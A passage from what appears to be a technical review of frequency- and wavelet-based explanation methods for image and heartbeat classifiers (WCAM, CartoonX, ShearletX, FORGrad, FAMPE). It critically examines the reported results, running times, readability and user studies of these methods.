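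The WCAM maps were more specific. For one panel that the network recognised, they marked three scales, from small details within the modules to the whole group of modules. The network recognised another panel in the Google image mainly by a grid pattern at the scale of 4 to 8 pixels, or about 0.8 to 1.6 metres. The IGN image lacked this pattern, and the network missed the panel there. In another example, importance moved to other scales and to things beside the panel.

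These are individual examples with weak statistical support. For each roof, Kasmi and colleagues compared how much the WCAM scale profile changed between the two pictures with how much the predicted probability changed. The correlation was only 0.18 (p = 0.19). They write that WCAM consistently captures the change in the network's behaviour, but a correlation this weak could easily be due to chance. The correlation and p-value together correspond to a sample of about 55 images, so the test could also have missed a real relationship.

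Comparing the images directly gave a clearer result. Across 4,321 pairs, the predicted probability tended to change more when the two images were less similar at scales above 8 pixels (correlation −0.41 between similarity and change). This comparison uses only the images and the network's output, without any attribution.

Kasmi and colleagues conclude that the network relies on coarse features that change between providers and on noisy fine detail. They base part of this argument on a second classifier, built on fixed wavelet filters, which performed about equally poorly on both providers' images. However, the 2024 version lists a true positive rate of 89% and a false negative rate of 48% for this classifier on Google images, which is inconsistent because the two rates must add up to 100%.

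### Did the wavelet maps lead to the remedy?

Kasmi and colleagues responded by blurring the training images and randomly deleting 20% of their wavelet coefficients. The 2024 version gives these results on IGN images:

| Training | F1 score | Panels found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on Google images | 0.44 | 30% | 4% |
| RandAugment, on Google images | 0.51 | 37% | 6% |
| Blur only, on Google images | 0.74 | 98% | 51% |
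| Blur and deleted coefficients, on Google images | 0.58 | 47% | 13% |
| Ordinary, on IGN images | 0.88 | 96% | 18% |

RandAugment, which applies random changes to the training images, was the best of the standard methods. Blur alone had a much higher F1 score than the combined method, but Kasmi and colleagues rejected it because it produced too many false alarms.

The improvement supports the idea that fine detail in the Google images made the network less reliable elsewhere. The reverse experiment supports it too, since a network trained on IGN images reached an F1 score of 0.91 on Google images. But the wavelet maps probably had only a limited role in finding the remedy. Kasmi and colleagues chose the strength of the blur by comparing the two providers' images by eye and removing the detail that only Google's contained. They already expected differences between cameras to affect mainly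 the finest scales.

They describe the unhelpful detail as 10 to 20 cm across. At 20 cm per pixel, the network's training images can't show separate details that small, so the blur must have removed coarser detail.

The study still shows what scale information can add to a heatmap. Saying that the network relies on a grid about a metre wide is more useful than saying that it relies on the roof, because the first explanation suggests what to check in the new images. It is uncertain whether that explanation is correct for most of the missed panels.

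### Finding an unknown reliance

In most of these cases, researchers already knew or suspected what the explanation would show, because they had planted the frequencies themselves or because other studies had described the effect of adversarial training. Such cases show that a method can confirm a suspicion. Finding an unsuspected reliance is harder, because there are many possible features to consider and the correct answer is unknown.

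Vielhaben and colleagues may have found such reliance in a network that sorts heartbeats into five types with 95.3% accuracy. For a normal heartbeat, the time map highlighted the sharp main spike, which cardiologists also use. But the frequency map assigned much of the relevance to frequency zero, which is the average level of the recording. Frequency zero was the most relevant frequency in 44.3% of the test recordings, and Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a shortcut.

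Nobody had planted this cue, and the time map did not reveal it. However, the recordings are padded to the same length, and if the padding consists of zeros, the relevance formula can assign relevance to the average even when the network does not use it, as it did for the signal (2, 0, 2, 0). If the network does use the average, this may not be a meaningless shortcut, because the average can depend on the amount of padding and therefore on how long the heartbeat lasted, which could be medically relevant.

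Adding the same small constant to every point of a recording, including the padding, would test the first possibility, because it changes only frequency zero. If the predictions stayed the same, the network would probably not be using the average.

The same idea works for images, and the solar panel pictures would suit it especially well because they show each roof twice. One could align the two pictures of a roof, then replace the IGN image's coefficients at the 4–8 pixel scale with those from the Google image. If the network depends on the grid pattern, it should detect the panel in the altered IGN image. The opposite replacement should make it miss the panel in the Google image.

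As a control, one could replace a different scale that has similar energy. If that restored the prediction just as often, the network would be responding to the Google images' general appearance, and the WCAM map would have been wrong about the grid. Unlike ordinary filtering, this test needs no baseline to stand in for removed detail, because the replacement detail comes from a real photograph of the same roof.

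## How readable are the explanations?

Frequency and wavelet explanations are easy to misread because several look like photographs or heatmaps but must be read differently. Suppose a classifier labels a 256-by-256-pixel photograph "zebra". The zebra stands on the right, with a tree at the upper left. The classifier relies mainly on the vertical stripes of the flank, which repeat every 6.4 pixels (40 cycles across the image), and partly on the animal's overall shape.

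### One photograph in five formats

A frequency map of this prediction is a square with the low frequencies at its centre. The stripes appear as two bright spots, about a third of the way from the centre to the left and right edges. Each position in the map stands for a frequency and a tilt, so both spots would stay where they are if the zebra stood on the left of the image. A newcomer could easily mistake the right-hand spot for the zebra.

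In a bar chart with eight equal frequency bands, each bar can reflect several different patterns. Stripes that repeat every 5.5 pixels and stripes that repeat every 7.5 pixels both raise the third bar, which covers 32 to 48 cycles per image. In a photograph of an animal, the lowest-frequency bar combines the animal's overall shape with the shading of the sky. Shapley methods usually need bands this wide to keep the computation manageable. In I-ASIDE, each bar is also an average over many photographs, so a tall bar may not apply to a particular one. The normalisation sets the shortest bar to zero, which a reader could mistake for no contribution.

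The nested grid of wavelet arrays is probably the easiest format to misread. With five scales, it has 15 arrays of detail and one thumbnail, and the zebra can appear in all 16. The stripes belong to the second-finest scale, whose arrays usually sit in the upper-left quarter of the grid. That quarter of the photograph contains the tree, so someone who read the grid as a picture would conclude that the classifier uses the tree. The sizes are also misleading, because the finest scale fills three quarters of the grid, while the thumbnail, which holds the broad brightness of the whole scene, fills about a thousandth.

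Enlarging each scale to the size of the photograph avoids the problem with positions and produces a set of heatmaps. The zebra's flank lights up at the second-finest scale and its body at coarser ones. The reader still has to know whether the maps share one colour range. If each map has its own, a peak score of 0.04 in one looks as bright as a peak of 4 in another. The coarse maps are also imprecise about location. At the fifth scale, a Haar coefficient covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a single bright block may include the zebra's back, some grass and a strip of sky.

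CartoonX and ShearletX return a masked image. If a classifier relied on black and white stripes in a photo and not on a tree, the stripes would stay sharp while the tree turned blurry or black. Kolek and colleagues warn that people should read a CartoonX picture as an image that is enough to keep the classification, not as a heatmap. Someone used to heatmaps might think that only the white stripes matter, although the classifier needs the contrast between white and black.

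ShearletX's mask values don't reliably rank the shearlet coefficients. When Kolek and colleagues inserted coefficients in order of mask value, the class probability rose quickly and then collapsed. Most mask values are close to 0 or 1, so the coefficients with values near 0 were inserted in arbitrary order.

Reading a masked image as a heatmap can still work better than one would expect. Another test ranked pixels by their magnitude in the ShearletX image, which is roughly what a heatmap reader does by eye. This ranking gave better insertion curves than the other methods on two of three classifiers, but not better deletion curves. The test used weaker penalties so that fewer pixels were completely black.

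### Failures, running times and settings

Some CartoonX pictures are unreadable even to people who know the rules for reading them. Kolek and colleagues show several failures that don't seem to explain the prediction, and note that other methods did little better on most of these photographs. They add that the network may have used evidence that makes no sense to people, so an unreadable picture could be a correct explanation of a strange decision. Checking how much of the class probability remains after masking would help to distinguish such a picture from a failed explanation.

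Mask explanations also take much longer than gradient methods. These are the reported times in seconds for one ImageNet photograph with MobileNetV3-Small:

| Method | CartoonX study | ShearletX study |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Pixel version of CartoonX | 34.09 | – |
| CartoonX | 45.10 | – |
| WaveletX | – | 7.99 |
| Smooth pixel mask | – | 11.61 |
| ShearletX | – | 54.26 |

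CartoonX takes 45 seconds per photograph, so 1,000 photographs would take about twelve and a half hours, compared with eight minutes for integrated gradients on the same hardware. The difference may be larger in practice, because Kolek and colleagues timed CartoonX with 16 noise samples per step but used 64 in their experiments. WaveletX takes a similar time per step but is faster than CartoonX overall, mainly because it runs for 300 steps instead of 2,000.

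Kolek and colleagues describe ShearletX as five times slower than smooth pixel masks and WaveletX, though their timings give a factor of 4.7 for smooth masks and 6.8 for WaveletX. ShearletX is slower because the shearlet transform takes more computation and, being highly redundant, requires a much larger mask. To speed it up, they suggest using a less redundant set of shearlets or training a network to supply a good starting mask.

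The running time matters more because users have to choose the sparsity penalty by hand. With no penalty, CartoonX returns the whole photograph in grey, and as the penalty rises, more of the picture turns blurry or black. Kolek and colleagues say that many combinations of penalties are possible for ShearletX, depending on how much detail people want. The tree in the zebra photograph could therefore vanish because the classifier ignores it, or because the penalty was too high to keep weak evidence. Comparing pictures made at several penalties would help show which, but five ShearletX pictures would take four and a half minutes.

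### Can people use them?

No one appears to have published a user study of frequency or wavelet explanations. Kasmi and colleagues argue that wavelet coefficients suit human perception because they capture edges, textures and patterns at different scales and orientations. This is plausible for a single coefficient, but people may not be able to understand a map of thousands of them.

*Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations* (Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars, 2021) is the closest study, and it concerns pixel heatmaps of networks that use fine detail. The researchers trained a vision transformer to tell photographs of faces from computer-generated ones. It was 99.97% accurate, but its accuracy fell to chance when they smoothed away the fine detail in the test images. Its heatmaps covered large parts of the image and gave people little idea of what was wrong with a face. A second network,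 trained on smoothed images, was 98.57% accurate, and its heatmaps marked visible faults such as odd teeth or mismatched earrings.

In one study, 84 people saw pairs of heatmaps and chose the one closer to their own idea of why the image was fake. They chose the second network's heatmaps 71% of the time. Most participants also said that the heatmaps had helped and that they had become better at spotting fakes, but the study did not measure whether they had improved.

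The two heatmaps in each pair explain different networks, so the votes don't show which explanation is more accurate. Someone who had to use the first network would learn nothing about it from the second's heatmap. The study did not include a frequency map, which might have shown without any retraining what the first network relied on.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows the limits of a heatmap. They darkened alternate pairs of pixel rows throughout the images of one class and added a small white square. The network's heatmaps spread over the face and background but did not highlight the square. After smoothing had weakened the row pattern, a newly trained network's heatmaps highlighted the square instead. The first heatmaps were in roughly the right place, since the pattern was everywhere, but nobody could have recognised a row pattern from them.

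Two other studies tested pictures that resemble masked images. *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) compared heatmaps, masked photographs and line drawings as explanations of a network that recognises facial expressions. The 19 people interviewed generally found a heatmap unhelpful without the photograph underneath. A masked photograph let them check whether the network had relied on the areas they would have looked at themselves.

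Zhang and colleagues then flashed the pictures to 176 people for a fraction of a second and asked which expression they conveyed. Longer viewing improved the answers for every format except the bare heatmap. At the shortest duration, 33 milliseconds, people did better with two kinds of line drawing than with the full photograph. This is mildly encouraging for ShearletX, whose pictures also consist largely of edges.

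But recognising a smile in a picture doesn't mean someone understands the network. Zhang and colleagues say they did not ask people to predict its behaviour. Masked photographs also have an advantage in recognition tests because they show part of the face. Similarly, anyone could identify the zebra in a CartoonX picture without learning how the classifier does it.

In *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022), people with little knowledge of neural networks compared pictures of clothing with reconstructions made from a classifier's internal activity. They could name many differences, but they were not asked to make predictions. People reading a CartoonX explanation face a similar task when they compare it with the original photograph.

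Evidence on debugging is more direct, but discouraging. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, heatmaps did not help the uninformed group notice a planted cue. A comparable test for wavelets could show people the explanation of the zebra photograph and ask whether the classifier would still label it "zebra" with the stripes blurred. If people predicted the label better with a wavelet map than with a heatmap, the effort of learning the format would be easier to justify.

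### Filtering the heatmap itself

A heatmap is also an image, so it has spatial frequencies. Grainy heatmaps have more high-frequency content than smooth ones. Some researchers try to make pixel heatmaps more readable by changing this content, which is a different aim from scoring the frequencies in a photograph.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, found that heatmaps based on gradients contain more high frequencies than heatmaps made by covering parts of the image and observing the output. They traced much of this high-frequency content to max-pooling, a step that shrinks the network's internal arrays by keeping only the largest value in each small block. The gradient flows back only to that value, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. Untrained networks showed this pattern too. Replacing max-pooling with averaging, which spreads the gradient evenly over the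 block, reduced the high-frequency content.

Their method, FORGrad, takes the Fourier transform of the gradient, removes everything above a cut-off frequency, transforms the rest back and passes it to the usual attribution method. They choose the cut-off separately for each network and attribution method, taking the value with the best insertion minus deletion score on 1,280 photographs. These are the scores for a ResNet50 on other photographs, with the time for 100 explanations:

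| Method | Original score | Filtered score | Seconds, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 41.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 48.3 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 | 40.6 |

Filtering slightly worsened VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of the image, although Muzellec and colleagues describe the improvement from filtering as consistent. Filtering also had a weaker effect on a vision transformer. The best method that works by covering parts of the image scored 0.41 but took 626 seconds.

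μ-Fidelity hardly changed. Muzellec and colleagues found that this score favours grainy maps, even random ones, which may partly explain why pixel methods beat WAM on it.

Filtered maps score higher, but they may not describe the network better. Muzellec and colleagues chose the cut-off to maximise the score they report, though on different photographs. A smooth map also inserts pixels in large connected patches, which a network may recognise sooner than scattered dots.

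They offer separate evidence that the removed part is noise. The filtered gradient predicted small changes in the network's output almost as well as the original, and better than shuffled or random gradients. That result depends on which changes one tests, because filtering also removes the gradient's sensitivity to fine detail. For the four-pixel model with the gradient (1, −1, 1, −1), removing the highest frequency leaves (0, 0, 0, 0), so the explanation gives every pixel zero importance. For a real network, a filtered gradient would predict no effect from any wave above the cut-off, including those that a Fourier heat map shows to cause many errors.

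### Is the grain part of the explanation?

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, treat the grain in gradient maps as a real property of the network. Most image networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. Its sharp corner at zero lets the network's output change abruptly as the input changes. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue theoretically that for images, where neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, more abrupt changes in the network's function produce more high-frequency content in its gradient map.

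They summarise a map's graininess by its expected frequency:

expected frequency = Σ ω · S(ω)

Here S(ω) is the share of the map's power at spatial frequency ω. The theory was tested by training otherwise identical networks with softplus, (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βx)), a smooth version of ReLU that approaches ReLU as β grows. On three datasets of small and medium-sized images, the expected frequency generally rose with β.

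They then asked what smoothing a map costs in faithfulness. A method such as SmoothGrad in effect explains a smoother network than the real one. They define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the gradients of these two networks. Nobody can usually compute the smoother network's gradient directly, so they measure how far the method shifts the expected frequency instead. These are their results for a small convolutional network, in arbitrary units:

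| Explanation | ReLU: frequency | ReLU: gap | Rounded: frequency | Rounded: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

The rounded network's plain gradient is smoother than the ReLU network's SmoothGrad map, and it has no gap. Training a smoother network can therefore produce more readable maps without altering the explanation afterwards, but this doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing ReLU network.

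On ImageNet, Mehrpanah and colleagues report that Grad-CAM has the largest gap in expected frequency from the plain gradient, for both a ResNet50 and a vision transformer. They list Grad-CAM's expected frequency for the ResNet50 as 1.133, but they probably meant 0.133, since the plain gradient's is 0.263 and the reported gap is 0.130.

The gap in expected frequency is a weak measure of faithfulness because it ignores position. If an explanation moved all the importance from the zebra to the tree but kept the same pattern, the gap would be zero. A large gap is evidence that a method has changed the map's pattern, but a map with a small gap can still be wrong.

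The two accounts of grain are partly compatible. A checkerboard from max-pooling can be the correct gradient for an infinitely small change and still poorly predict the effect of a visible one, because a slight change in the image can make a different value the largest in its block. Filtering is reasonable for seeing roughly where the evidence is, but checking whether a network relies on fine detail requires the unfiltered gradient, since the filter would remove the evidence. Heatmaps by scale are a useful compromise because they put the grain in a separate map and leave the coarser maps clear.

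### Frequencies inside the method, pixels in the result

*Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2025) uses frequencies to compute an explanation but returns an ordinary pixel heatmap. The method, FAMPE, changes the image in ten small steps that make the original label less likely. At each step, it makes 20 noisy variants of the image and averages their gradients. To score a pixel, it multiplies the change in the pixel's value at each step by that step's average gradient, then adds up the results.

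To make the variants, FAMPE splits the spectrum at the radius that contains 90% of the image's energy. It multiplies the low band by α and the high band by 1 − α, with separate random noise in each. Yavari and colleagues compared it with AttEXplore, a similar method that treats all frequencies alike, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs:

| Network | Best α | Insertion, AttEXplore | Insertion, FAMPE |
|---|---|---|---|
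| MaxViT-T | 0.1 | 0.383 | 0.442 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.4 | 0.532 | 0.531 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.7 | 0.345 | 0.358 |
| VGG-16 | 0.8 | 0.280 | 0.291 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8 | 0.477 | 0.503 |

FAMPE took about 0.3 seconds per image, almost the same as AttEXplore. Choosing α separately for each photograph raised the average insertion score from 0.425 to 0.460 but took nearly three times as long. Because that choice uses a short version of the insertion test, Yavari and colleagues also checked whether the maps highlighted the labelled object. On MaxViT-T, the highest point fell on the object in 69% of images for FAMPE with the fixed α and 64% for AttEXplore, but on Inception-v3 FAMPE did slightly worse, with 87% against 89%.

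Yavari and colleagues suggest that the best α may indicate which band matters most to a network. This is hard to conclude from α alone, because α changes the strength of each band in the image as well as the strength of the noise. At α = 0.1, for example, the network receives images with most of their broad shading removed.

For the zebra image, FAMPE would return a single heatmap that highlights the animal's flank. Anyone who has used a saliency map would recognize the format, but the heatmap would not show whether the classifier had used the stripes or the shape of the body.
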